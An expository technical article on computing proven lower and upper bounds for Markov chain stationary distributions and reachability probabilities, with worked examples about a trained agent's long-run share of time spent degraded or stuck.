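# Sound bounds on the stationary distribution of Markov chains, and their use for certifying the long-run behaviour of trained agents

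## Markov chains, stationary distributions and sound bounds

An operator who leaves a software agent running indefinitely will want to know what share of its time the agent will spend in a bad condition, such as working at reduced quality or not working at all. If a finite Markov chain describes the agent and its surroundings, this question has an exact answer. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and its stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. Researchers use Markov chains to study queues, lossy communication channels, chemical reactions and the spread of disease.

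Model checkers, which are programs that compute whether a formal model has a stated property, can already take the operator's question as input. *The S Operator*, a manual page for the popular model checker PRISM, gives the example S<0.05 [ queue_size / max_size > 0.75 ], which means that the long-run probability of the queue being more than 75% full is below 0.05. An operator could replace the condition on the queue with "the agent is degraded or stuck". The operator also needs assurance that the computed number is right. Methods that provide this assurance for large chains of any structure date only from 2023.

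### States, actions and policies

P(s, t) is the probability that a chain in state s moves to state t in one step. These probabilities form the transition matrix P, and each of its rows sums to 1. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state must include anything in the past that affects the future. For example, if an agent behaves differently after three failed attempts than after one, the state must include a count of failed attempts.

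The following chain has four states and is small enough to solve by hand.

| From \ to | Start | Working | Degraded | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Working | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One agent in ten gets stuck at the start and stays stuck. The others work, but they degrade about once in every twenty working steps and then have an even chance of recovering at each step.

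A Markov decision process extends a Markov chain with the choices an agent makes. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A Markov chain is the special case with one action per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, illustrates this with a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A die decides most moves. The player may choose which fruit to pick only when the die lands on the basket, so those are the only states where the model has more than one action.

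A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. It is memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state. Fixing a memoryless policy σ leaves no choices open, so the decision process becomes a Markov chain, called the induced chain. Its probability of moving from s to t is the probability that the action σ(s) leads from s to t. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues first computed the policy with the best chance of winning, then used its induced chain to compute the probability that this policy gets all the cherries picked before the raven arrives. It was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for the policy that maximizes this probability. Similarly, one can ask what share of time a policy trained for some other purpose spends in a bad condition in the long run.

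The policy can also be a neural network. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a state is a list of whole numbers. The network takes this list as input and computes one output per action, and these outputs determine which available action the agent takes. The software builds the induced chain by starting in the initial state, running the network in every state it can reach, and adding only the successors of the chosen action. Other policies pick actions at random. To get the probability of moving from s to t in their induced chain, one multiplies, for each action, the probability that the policy picks it in s by the probability that it leads from s to t, and adds the products (*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2025).

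Policies that use the whole past are harder to model with a finite Markov chain. In the construction of *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), the states of the induced chain are entire histories, and an agent that never stops has infinitely many histories. If the policy needs only a bounded amount of memory, the modeller can keep the chain finite by including that memory in the state.

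According to *COOL-MC* (2026), which concerns maintenance policies for a network of bridges, the induced chain fully characterises a policy's observable behaviour: the states it visits, the transitions it takes and the probabilities of all outcomes. This applies to the policy's behaviour in the model, so if the model's probabilities for the environment are wrong, the induced chain's are wrong too.

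### The long-run share as a limit of averages

Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that the chain is in state s after i steps from a given start. The stationary distribution assigns to s the number

π(s) = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) · [p₁(s) + p₂(s) + … + pₙ(s)].

Both papers behind the recent general methods use this definition: *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) and *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (Mertens, Katoen and colleagues, 2024). For finite n, the expression is the expected fraction of the first n steps that the chain spends in s, so its limit π(s) is a long-run share of time. This share is an average over all possible runs and may not match the share in any single run.

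The definition of π(s) uses averages because pₙ(s), the probability of being in s after n steps, does not always have a limit. For example, a chain with two states, A and B, might always move from one to the other. Starting from A, the probability of being in A after 1, 2, 3, 4 steps is 0, 1, 0, 1, and it keeps alternating. The running averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, and they converge to 1/2, which is the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in each state.

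Chains with such a fixed rhythm are called periodic, and they also cause problems for algorithms that repeatedly multiply by P. Meggendorfer removes the periodicity with a standard trick, which scales all the original probabilities by 1 − α, for some α between 0 and 1, and adds α to each state's probability of staying where it is. The new matrix is αI + (1 − α)P, where I is the identity matrix. This slows the chain equally in every state, so the long-run shares don't change. For the alternating chain with α = 1/2, each state now leads to A or B with equal probability, and the plain limit exists.

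### Bottom components and the decomposition

Computing the limit of averages starts with finding the chain's bottom components. A bottom component ("bottom strongly connected component", or BSCC, in the papers) is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves once inside. The example chain has two, {Working, Degraded} and {Stuck}. Start belongs to neither, because nothing leads back to it.

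Two textbook facts, which Meggendorfer restates, make these components useful. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain sooner or later enters a bottom component and stays there. And inside the component it visits every state infinitely often. A state outside all bottom components therefore has a long-run share of exactly zero, however many steps the chain spends there early on. For a state s in a bottom component B,

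π(s) = (probability of reaching B) × (share of s within B).

The share within B does not depend on which state the chain entered through. Where the chain starts matters only because it affects the probability of ending up in each component.

Within a single bottom component, the shares are the only solution of the linear equations π = πP that sums to 1. Here π is the row of shares, and P is restricted to the component's states. Each state's share must equal the total that arrives from all states in one step. Meggendorfer writes the equation as Pπ = π, but when the rows of P sum to 1, the solution to that version gives every state an equal share. Mertens and colleagues put π on the left, which is correct for such a P.

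PRISM's documentation describes the same procedure in three steps: finding the bottom components, solving the equations for each, and computing the probability of reaching each. The first step takes little computation because it needs only the graph of possible moves, and known algorithms do it in time proportional to the size of that graph.

For the example chain, the equation for Working is

π(Working) = 0.95 · π(Working) + 0.5 · π(Degraded).

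This gives 0.05 · π(Working) = 0.5 · π(Degraded), so Working has ten times the share of Degraded. Within their component the shares are 10/11 and 1/11. The chain reaches this component with probability 0.9 and Stuck with probability 0.1. Multiplying gives the exact solution:

| State | Probability of reaching its component | Share within the component | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (in no bottom component) | – | 0 |
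| Working | 0.9 | 10/11 | 9/11 ≈ 0.818 |
| Degraded | 0.9 | 1/11 | 9/110 ≈ 0.082 |
| Stuck | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An operator who counts both Degraded and Stuck as bad gets a bad share of 2/11, or about 18%.

The equation π = πP alone does not determine a unique distribution for the whole chain. It holds for any c between 0 and 1 if the component {Working, Degraded} has total weight c, split ten to one, and Stuck has the remaining 1 − c. Many textbooks call each of these solutions a stationary distribution. The definition by averages takes into account where the chain starts, so it selects only the solution with c = 0.9.

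A small change in policy can change the bottom components, and therefore the long-run behaviour. Suppose the agent had another action in Degraded, a restart that leads to Working with probability 0.9 and to Stuck with probability 0.1. A policy that always restarts leaves Degraded after one step, so until it reaches Stuck it spends only about 1 step in 21 in Degraded, compared with 1 in 11 under the old policy. In a short trial it may well look like the better policy. But {Working, Degraded} is no longer a bottom component, because the chain can now leave it. Stuck is the only bottom component, so its long-run share is 1. An agent that starts in Working reaches Stuck after 210 steps on average.

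### Average reward

Operators often care about a quantity such as output or cost and not only about time. Attach a reward r(s) to each state. The average reward is the expected reward per step over an unlimited run; the papers call it mean payoff or long-run average. It follows from the stationary distribution by a weighted sum:

average reward = sum over all states s of π(s) · r(s).

If each step yields 1 unit of output in Working, 0.4 in Degraded and 0 in Stuck, the example chain produces 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.082, or about 0.85 units per step.

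If the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 in all others, every term of the sum but one is zero, and the average reward is that state's share of time. With a reward of 1 in both Degraded and Stuck, the average reward is the bad share, 2/11. Any method that computes average rewards can therefore compute stationary distributions, one state or set of states at a time. Meggendorfer takes this approach because proven bounds on average reward already existed, even though solving for one average reward takes about as much work as solving for all the shares at once.

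### Sound bounds and two measures of error

Real models may have millions of states, often too many to solve the equations exactly. Software then starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Common model checkers have stopped this iteration too early, with results that were badly wrong. Sound bounds are a lower and an upper number proven to enclose the true value however early the computation stops, although stopping early makes them wide. If an operator can tolerate a bad share of 20%, bounds of 0.15 and 0.19 prove that the limit is met. Bounds of 0.15 and 0.25 leave the question undecided, as does a single estimate of 0.18 with no known error.

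Meggendorfer states the problem as follows: given a chain, a start and a precision ε > 0, compute l(s) and u(s) in [0, 1] for every state s such that l(s) ≤ π(s) ≤ u(s) and u(s) − l(s) ≤ ε.

*Stochastic Aggregation with Prescribed Resources and Additive Delay* (2026) gives a short argument for simple, sound bounds on the average reward. If r is the column vector of rewards, the entries of Pᴺr are the expected rewards N steps from now, one for each starting state. Because π = πP, the average of these entries weighted by π is still the average reward. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest entries, so these are lower and upper bounds for every N, and we can compute them without knowing how fast the chain converges.

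Applied to the component {Working, Degraded} with a reward of 1 in Degraded, the method gives these bounds on the share of Degraded, whose true value is 1/11 ≈ 0.0909:

| Multiplications N | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.0725 | 0.2750 |
| 3 | 0.0826 | 0.1738 |
| 9 | 0.0908 | 0.0916 |

After nine multiplications the gap is below 0.001. On the whole example chain, the same method gives sound but useless bounds. With a reward of 1 in Stuck, the entry for Stuck is always 1 and the entry for Working is always 0, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1. The bounds for the alternating chain also fail to tighten until we add the extra probability of staying put. A general method has to treat each bottom component separately and find sound bounds on the probability of reaching each one. Multiplying the two lower bounds together, and the two upper bounds together,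 then gives bounds on the overall shares.

The precision ε in Meggendorfer's problem is an absolute error, the difference between two numbers. Relative error divides that difference by the true value. For Degraded, with its overall share of 0.082, an absolute error of 0.001 is a relative error of a little over 1%, so either measure would serve. For rare states, a small absolute error can be a large relative error. Suppose an agent spends one step in 500,000 in a dangerous state, a share of 0.000002. The bounds 0 and 0.001 meet an absolute precision of 0.001, but the operator cannot tell from them whether the danger never arises or arises once in a thousand steps. A relative precision of 0.001 would fix the share to within two billionths.

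Relative precision is also more demanding than absolute precision when the true value is zero. Mertens and colleagues define the relative error of any nonzero answer as infinite in that case, so an algorithm must identify exactly which states have zero share. Searching for bottom components identifies these states if the chain's possible moves are known. Mertens and colleagues guarantee both absolute and relative precision, and note that the 2023 method guarantees only absolute precision.

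The choice also matters when a bad condition covers many states, as it does in most detailed models. Absolute errors can add up. With 5,000 bad states and a gap of 0.0001 for each, the bounds on their total may be as much as 0.5 apart. One remedy is to set the reward to 1 in all the bad states and bound the long-run average reward directly. Relative errors do not add up in this way. If each estimated share is within 0.1% of its true value, their sum is also within 0.1% of the true total.

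## How model checkers came to compute lower and upper bounds, up to 2020

A long-run share is the probability of reaching a bottom component multiplied by the share within that component. Both factors are solutions of linear equations, which model checkers have mostly solved by iteration. Until 2014, model checkers had no reliable test for when to stop iterating.

### Direct solution and the power method

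The direct method gives the exact answer, apart from rounding, in time polynomial in the number of states, but it can run out of time or memory on large components. In Meggendorfer's 2023 experiments, which allowed 8 GB of memory and five minutes per model, it ran out of time on a component with 9,440 states and out of memory on one with 27,766. A full matrix for 27,766 states has about 771 million entries, or 6.2 GB at eight bytes each. Most of these entries are usually zero, and iterative methods need to store only the nonzero entries and a few lists with one number per state.

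The iterative method for computing the shares within a component is the power method. It starts with any distribution v over the component's states and repeatedly multiplies it by P, which gives vP, vP², vP³ and so on. If the component is aperiodic, these distributions converge to the stationary distribution. PRISM computes long-run shares this way.

In the component {Working, Degraded} of the example chain, the probability of being in Degraded after starting in Working is 0.05 after one step, 0.0725 after two and 0.0826 after three. Its distance from the true share, 1/11, is multiplied by 0.45 at every step. This factor is an eigenvalue of P, a number λ such that xP = λx for some nonzero row vector x. The largest eigenvalue of a transition matrix is always 1, and the stationary distribution is the corresponding x whose entries sum to 1. In the long run, each step multiplies the error by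 the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. Reducing the error to less than a thousandth of its initial size takes nine steps if this value is 0.45, and almost seven million if it is 0.999999.

### When small changes hide large errors

The customary rule is to stop iterating once two successive results differ by less than a threshold, usually 10⁻⁶. Model checkers have used it both for long-run shares and for the probability of reaching a set of states. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that for reachability the threshold has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

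A little algebra shows why. Suppose the error shrinks by a factor λ at each step. If the error is now e, it was e/λ one step earlier, so the last change was e/λ − e, and therefore

error = last change × λ / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.45, the error is slightly smaller than the last change. With λ = 0.999999, it is about a million times larger.

Model checkers use value iteration to compute the probability of reaching a set of target states. It gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. Then it repeatedly replaces the value of each non-target state with the average value of its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities. After k steps, a state's value is the probability of reaching the target within k steps, so the values rise towards the probabilities of ever reaching it.

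Suppose an agent waits in a state from which it moves to success with probability 10⁻⁷ and to failure with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays where it is. By symmetry, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. Value iteration gives the waiting state the value ½ · (1 − (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)ᵏ) after k steps, and the outcome depends on the stopping rule:

| Stopping rule | Steps taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
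| Change below 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Relative change below 10⁻⁶ | about 912,000 | about 0.083 |
| (true value) | – | 0.5 |

The first step changes the value by only 10⁻⁷, so the first rule ends the computation immediately. The second rule, which divides each change by the new value, runs the iteration much longer, but the result is still too small by a factor of six.

Value iteration can converge slowly even without tiny probabilities. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) describes a chain with a row of stages. At each stage the chain advances with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls back to the first stage. Every visit to the last stage earns a reward of 1/2, and the chain visits that stage twice on average before finishing, so the expected total reward is 1. With 20 stages and a stopping threshold of 2⁻²⁰, just under 10⁻⁶, value iteration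 stops after 21 steps and returns about 0.0000014 for the first stage.

Widely used software makes such errors. Baier and colleagues tested two model checkers on a decision process with 41 states, where the correct probability was 0.5. MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks, which were not designed to cause errors. Baier and colleagues recount earlier warnings. Bell and Haverkort had reported serious precision problems in software that computes long-run shares for continuous-time Markov chains. Wimmer and colleagues had identified the stopping rule as a possible source of error but had not offered a replacement.

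Meggendorfer later used a four-state chain to show how badly the rule can fail for stationary distributions. When a parameter of this chain is 10⁻⁷ or less, PRISM's "explicit" engine stops immediately and returns about (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3). The correct shares are about (1/9, 2/9, 4/9, 2/9). If the second state were bad and the operator could tolerate a share of 20%, an operator relying on PRISM's figure of 16.7% would accept a system whose true figure is 22.2%.

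Meggendorfer attributes the error to a second eigenvalue very close to the first. The numbers are consistent with a chain made of two pairs of states, with very rare moves between the pairs. Suppose the first and fourth states form one pair, and the second and third form the other. In both the wrong and the correct result, one state in each pair has twice the probability of the other, so the iteration got that ratio right. But the wrong result gives each pair a total probability of 1/2, as an even starting distribution would, while the true totals are 1/3 and 2/3. The rare moves between pairs change the result so little per step that the iteration stops before it corrects these totals.

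PRISM's default engine, "hybrid", iterates differently and reached the right answer on this chain after about 100 million iterations. On a slight variation of the chain, it too stopped immediately with a wrong result.

One could instead fix the number of steps in advance, but choosing it well requires knowing the second eigenvalue. According to Meggendorfer, finding that eigenvalue is as hard as finding the stationary distribution. A crude bound on the eigenvalue is easy to get but leads to an exponential number of steps, far more than most models need. As of 2023, Meggendorfer knew of no general test of whether the power method's current result was already accurate.

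### Interval iteration for reachability

For reachability, such a test has existed since 2014, when Haddad and Monmege, and independently Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, published methods that compute an upper bound alongside the lower one. Haddad and Monmege called their method interval iteration. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls the approach "bounded value iteration" and cites a 2005 work as a forerunner.

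On a Markov chain, the software first searches the graph for all states that cannot reach the target. It fixes their value at 0 and the value of the target states at 1. For each remaining state it keeps a lower value that starts at 0 and an upper value that starts at 1. At each step it replaces each value with the weighted average of the corresponding values of the state's successors. It stops when the lower and upper values are close enough, and it can return their midpoint, which is off by at most half the gap.

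Both values remain correct bounds at every step. The true probabilities satisfy the averaging equations, so averaging leaves them unchanged. If every lower value is at most the true one, then an average of lower values is at most the same average of true values, which is the true value itself. The same reasoning applies to the upper values. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) includes a formal proof of this property and also covers rounding errors, which the argument here ignores.

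The initial graph search is essential. In the example chain, Stuck leads only to itself, so if its upper value for reaching Working started at 1, it would never fall. In a decision process, an agent may also be able to choose to go round a loop, whose states can keep one another's upper values at 1. Haddad and Monmege's method merges these states into one before computing the bounds. Induced chains do not need this step.

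In the 10⁻⁷ case, the lower and upper values after k steps are

½ · (1 − (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)ᵏ) and ½ · (1 + (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)ᵏ).

After k steps the gap between the bounds is (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)ᵏ, which takes about 69 million steps to fall to 10⁻⁶. The midpoint equals the true value, 0.5, from the start, but the bounds cannot prove that the value is close to 0.5 until the gap is small. Plain value iteration would need about as many steps to get equally close to 0.5, and it was faster in the table only because it stopped too early. An operator who only needs to know that the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 20% has proof after about 2.6 million steps, when the lower bound passes 0.2.

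### Expected rewards and the search for a starting bound

Interval iteration can start from an upper bound of 1 when it computes a probability, but an expected total, such as the number of steps before an agent gets stuck, has no fixed upper bound. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a simple formula for one. Suppose the chain has n states and is sure to reach an end state, its smallest nonzero transition probability is p, and the reward for each step is at most r. From any state, some path leads to the end in at most n steps, so in every block of n steps the chain ends with probability at least pⁿ. The expected number of blocks is therefore at most 1/pⁿ. The total reward in each block is at most n · r, so the expected total is at most n · r / pⁿ.

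The policy that always restarts when degraded needs only a chain with three states, Working, Degraded and Stuck, whose smallest transition probability is 0.05. With a reward of 1 per step until the agent gets stuck, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/0.05³ = 24,000 steps, while the true expectation from Working is 210. This overestimate slows interval iteration only modestly, because the gap between the bounds shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. Reaching a gap of 10⁻⁶ takes about 5,000 iterations from 24,000 and about 4,000 from 210. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. With 1,000 states and the same smallest probability, it exceeds 10¹³⁰⁰, which is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers, whose limit is about 10³⁰⁸.

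Baier and colleagues found more usable starting bounds by bounding the expected number of visits to each state. If a chain that is in a state leaves it for good with probability q, the expected number of visits to that state, counting the current one, is 1/q. The restarting agent leaves Working for good with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and Degraded for good with probability 0.1. It therefore makes 200 expected visits to Working and 10 to Degraded, which add up to the true 210. These probabilities are hard to compute exactly in a large model, so Baier and colleagues use safe upper bounds on the visits, which they derive mainly from the graph. Hartmanns and Kaminski describe the resulting bounds as very conservative in practice and say they take many iterations to tighten. In 2024, Mertens and colleagues applied interval iteration to expected visits as a step towards computing the stationary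 distribution.

Rewards cause a second problem because iteration can make a valid bound worse. Suppose a state s₁ earns 6 and leads to s₂, which earns nothing and either returns to s₁ or ends the run, with equal probability. The expected total rewards from s₁ and s₂ are 12 and 6. Upper bounds of 14 and 10 are therefore valid, but one step of iteration turns them into 16 and 7, so the bound for s₁ becomes looser. Baier and colleagues avoid this by keeping the old value whenever the new one is worse.

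They also reduced the work by splitting the model into its strongly connected components, the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. In this "topological" version, the software finishes one component before moving on to those that lead into it, so it updates only one component's states at a time.

### Sound and optimistic value iteration

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) removed the need for a starting bound. A state is undecided if it is outside the target but can still reach it. For each undecided state s, the method computes x(s), the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and y(s), the probability of still being undecided after k steps. Let u be the highest probability of eventually reaching the target from any undecided state. A run from s that reaches the target either does so within k steps or is still undecided after k steps and reaches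 it later. Once a run is in an undecided state, it reaches the target with probability at most u, so the probability of eventually reaching the target from s is at most x(s) + y(s) · u.

For the state whose true probability is u, this means u ≤ x + y · u, or

u ≤ x / (1 − y).

This state is unknown, so the software takes the largest of these ratios over all undecided states. The smallest ratio is a lower bound by the same argument. The gap between the final bounds for s is y(s) times the difference between the largest and smallest ratios, so it is small if few runs are still undecided or if the ratios are close together.

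The 10⁻⁷ case has only one undecided state. After one step, x = 10⁻⁷ and 1 − y = 2·10⁻⁷, so both ratios are exactly 0.5 and the computation is finished, whereas interval iteration took 69 million steps. In Quatmann and Katoen's own example, the true probability is 0.75, but standard value iteration in both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 at a threshold of 10⁻⁶. Interval iteration got the right answer in roughly 300,000 steps. The new method took three steps on a version of the example without choices.

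These examples are unusually easy for the method, because all their undecided states have the same chance of success. Suppose the agent first moves, with equal probability, to either the waiting state from before or a new one. The new one leads to success with probability 10⁻⁷ and to failure with probability 3·10⁻⁷, so its chance of success is 0.25. The ratios now stay at 0.25 and 0.5, and the gap closes only as runs leave the waiting states, which takes about 59 million steps for a gap of 10⁻⁶. The topological version avoids this delay, because it solves each waiting state separately and exactly before it solves the start state.

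Quatmann and Katoen compared their method, sound value iteration, with interval iteration on 130 combinations of a model and a property, with a precision of 10⁻⁶. Sound value iteration never needs more iterations than interval iteration when both start from the same bounds, and in these tests it needed fewer on almost all combinations. The average speed-up was about 20%. The topological version was the fastest of the sound methods, and its running times were competitive even with those of ordinary value iteration, which does not guarantee the accuracy of its results.

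Hartmanns and Kaminski observed that ordinary value iteration usually returns an accurate result, but without a proof that it is accurate. Their method, optimistic value iteration, runs ordinary value iteration until it meets the usual stopping rule. It then guesses an upper bound by raising every value slightly, for instance by one part in a million, and applies one more iteration to the guess. If no state's value rises, the guess is a true upper bound.

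To prove this, let Φ be one step of iteration and U the guessed values, and suppose Φ(U) ≤ U in every state. Iteration from zero starts below U, and each step preserves order, so after n steps its values are at most Φⁿ(U), which is at most U. These values converge to the true ones, so the true values cannot exceed U either.

One step is enough to check a guess, even when convergence takes millions of steps. In the 10⁻⁷ case, a guess of 0.6 falls to 0.59999998 after one step, which proves that the true value is at most 0.6. A guess of 0.4 rises to 0.40000002, so it fails the test.

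When a guess fails, the software runs ordinary value iteration again with a stricter threshold and makes a new guess. With the default settings, this helps little in the 10⁻⁷ case. A guess one millionth above the lower value cannot reach 0.5 until the lower value is within about a millionth of 0.5. The method therefore makes more than twenty failed guesses and takes roughly 70 million steps.

Optimistic value iteration does much better on typical models. *Optimistic Value Iteration* reports experiments on 94 benchmark cases, half with probabilities and half with expected rewards. In most of them, the method took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. In many of the cases with a larger overhead, ordinary value iteration gave a wrong answer. For probabilities, none of the three sound methods was clearly the fastest when each did only the preparation it required. When all three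 worked on identically prepared models, the optimistic method was faster than the other two on all but six cases. Its advantage was clearer for expected rewards, where it also needs no starting upper bound.

In theory, the method might never finish. A guess can be a true upper bound and still fail the test, because the test requires that no state's value rise. This could happen with every new guess. Hartmanns and Kaminski saw it only in artificial examples, with guesses that their software would not have made. Even then, the method would not return a wrong answer.

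### Stationary bounds for special classes of chain

Interval iteration does not work for the stationary distribution π within a bottom component. Suppose the row vectors l and u are lower and upper bounds on π. Multiplying both by the transition matrix P gives valid bounds again, because πP = π. But each row of P sums to 1, so the entries of lP have the same sum as those of l, and the entries of uP have the same sum as those of u. The total gap therefore never shrinks, and lower bounds that all start at 0 stay there. Meggendorfer's general algorithm of 2023 avoids this problem by using average rewards. Earlier methods with proven bounds relied on some special structure in the chain.

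Bušić and Fourneau published bounds in 2011 for chains in which every state has a transition to one common state, and Fourneau and Quessette followed in 2012 with converging bounds for such chains. To see why this condition helps, suppose every state moves to the common state c with probability at least δ. Each step can then be treated as a jump to c with probability δ, whatever the current state, and otherwise as a move according to the remaining probabilities. After a jump, the chain's position depends only on the steps taken since, so software can compute the probability of each position without knowing where the chain was before. For each state, adding up the probabilities of being there in the cases where the last jump happened within the past n steps gives a lower bound. These lower bounds sum to 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, because (1 − δ)ⁿ is the probability that no jump happened in that time. Adding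 (1 − δ)ⁿ to a state's lower bound gives an upper bound.

The component {Working, Degraded} meets the condition, since both states move to Working with probability at least 0.5. The shortfall halves at each step, and after three steps the bounds on the share of Degraded are 0.049 and 0.174. The condition also holds if every step has some chance of resetting the agent to the same initial state. It fails for a long queue that changes by at most one customer at a time, because no single length is within one step of all the others.

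Time-reversible chains are a second special class. In these, the flow between any two states is the same in both directions: π(s) · P(s, t) = π(t) · P(t, s). A component with two states always has this property, but a chain that cycles from A to B to C and back to A does not. Bressan, Peserico and Pretto (2018), in *On approximating the stationary distribution of time-reversible Markov chains*, studied how to estimate the share of a single state v when the chain is too large to examine in full. Their algorithm can only simulate steps and look up the transition probabilities between states it has visited.

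In a reversible chain, the shares of neighbouring states s and t have the ratio π(t)/π(s) = P(s, t)/P(t, s). Multiplying these ratios along a simulated path gives the weight π(t)/π(v) of each state t on it. The weights of all states add up to 1/π(v), so estimating this total gives an estimate of π(v). The algorithm draws states at random in proportion to their shares and estimates the total from repeated draws, which become more likely as the distinct states already drawn make up more of the total weight.

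The advantage is greatest for rare states. Straightforward simulation takes a number of steps roughly proportional to τ/π(v), where τ is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is close to stationary from any start. For a state with π(v) = 0.000002, that is about 500,000 · τ steps. The number of steps the new algorithm takes does not depend on π(v) and is at most about τ times the square root of the number of states, or 1,000 · τ for a chain with a million states. Both figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

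However, the estimate has the promised relative precision only with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, so it is not a sound bound in the sense used for the other methods. The guarantee also requires the user to know the mixing time in advance, which measures how slowly the chain converges. For a reversible chain, the mixing time is long when the second eigenvalue is close to 1 in absolute value.

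## The 2023 method: bounds from average reward and partial exploration

Meggendorfer's 2023 algorithm gives bounds on the stationary distribution of any finite Markov chain. Within each bottom component, it computes each state's share as an average reward. It finds the components by sampling paths through the chain and can finish without building the whole model.

### A state's share as an average reward

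To bound the share of a state s within its bottom component, the algorithm gives s a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. The average reward is then the share of s. Value iteration computes the expected total reward over n steps from each state t of the component:

vₙ₊₁(t) = r(t) + sum over all states t′ of P(t, t′) · vₙ(t′).

These totals keep growing, but their increase per step approaches the average reward. At every step, the smallest increase across all states is a lower bound on the share, and the largest is an upper bound.

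In the component {Working, Degraded}, with a reward of 1 in Degraded and totals that start at 0, the iteration goes as follows:

| Steps | Total from Working | Total from Degraded | Smallest increase | Largest increase | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 1.775 | 0.0725 | 0.275 | 0.2025 |
| 4 | 0.2051 | 1.9488 | 0.0826 | 0.1738 | 0.0911 |

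At the third step, for example, the total from Working is 0.95 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 1.5 = 0.1225, an increase of 0.0725. The total from Degraded is 1 + 0.5 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 1.5 = 1.775, an increase of 0.275. The true share, 1/11 ≈ 0.0909, lies between the two increases in every row.

When the values start at zero, each iteration adds the rewards of one further step of the chain, so these are the same bounds that came earlier from multiplying the reward vector by P. The bounds also hold for any other starting values. One iteration changes a vector of values v by r + Pv − v. The average of these changes, weighted by the true shares π, is πr + πPv − πv. The last two terms cancel because πP = π, leaving the average reward πr, so the earlier argument about weighted averages applies.

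The software can therefore start from a guess. If it starts with 0 for Working and 1.8 for Degraded, the first step raises these values by 0.09 and 0.10, which proves that the share of Degraded is between 9% and 10%. Meggendorfer suggests using a heuristic guess or values from an earlier computation. The bounds are correct even if the guess is poor, but the computation then takes longer.

In the example, each step multiplies the width by 0.45, the second eigenvalue of the component. The method therefore converges at the same rate as the power method and is slow on the same chains. Unlike the power method, it gives bounds that stay wide until the result is accurate. Both of Meggendorfer's approaches, equation solving and sampling, found the right shares on the four-state chain for which PRISM reported wrong ones.

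The gap between the bounds can only shrink to zero if every state has the same average reward, as is the case within a bottom component. In *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) looked for a stopping rule that would also work for models without this property. Puterman's 1994 textbook had conjectured that the computation could stop when the gap between the smallest and largest increases no longer shrinks. Ashok and colleagues refuted this with a two-state decision process whose best possible average reward is α. The increases are 0.9α and α in both of the first two steps, so the rule stops the computation while the gap is still 0.1α, which can be arbitrarily large because α can be any positive number. They instead applied value iteration to each component separately and combined the results with bounds on reachability.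 The 2023 algorithm has the same structure.

### Fewer iterations, because shares sum to 1

Computing each state's share separately in a component with a thousand states takes a thousand runs of value iteration, but the algorithm can often skip most of them. Because the shares within a component sum to 1, each state's share is at most 1 minus the sum of the other states' lower bounds and at least 1 minus the sum of their upper bounds.

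In the example, the bounds of 0.0826 and 0.1738 on Degraded imply that the share of Working is between 0.8262 and 0.9174, so Working needs no iteration of its own. The saving is larger when a chain spends most of its time in a few states. If ten states in a chain of 1,000 have lower bounds that sum to 0.9999, each of the other 990 has a share of at most 0.0001. The algorithm can stop there if the required precision is 0.0001. It computes nothing specific to each rare state, so its bounds don't distinguish a state visited once in 20,000 steps from one visited once in a billion.

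To keep the memory advantage of iterative methods, the software has to compute each state's share to its final precision before it starts on the next state. If it is to improve a state's bounds later, it has to store that state's list of totals.

### Leaving out states that the chain seldom reaches

The other factor in a long-run share is the probability of reaching the component. Interval iteration bounds this probability by updating every state in the model at every step, which is impossible if the model is too large to build. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), which extends and corrects work from 2014, describes how to update only the states on sampled paths. This is sound because replacing a state's bounds with the weighted averages of its successors' bounds keeps them valid, no matter which states the software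 updates or in what order. A state that the software has not yet built has the bounds 0 and 1.

The faster methods of 2018 and 2019 do not fit this scheme. According to Brázdil and colleagues, sound value iteration must update all states together, and optimistic value iteration does not maintain the upper bounds that guide the sampling.

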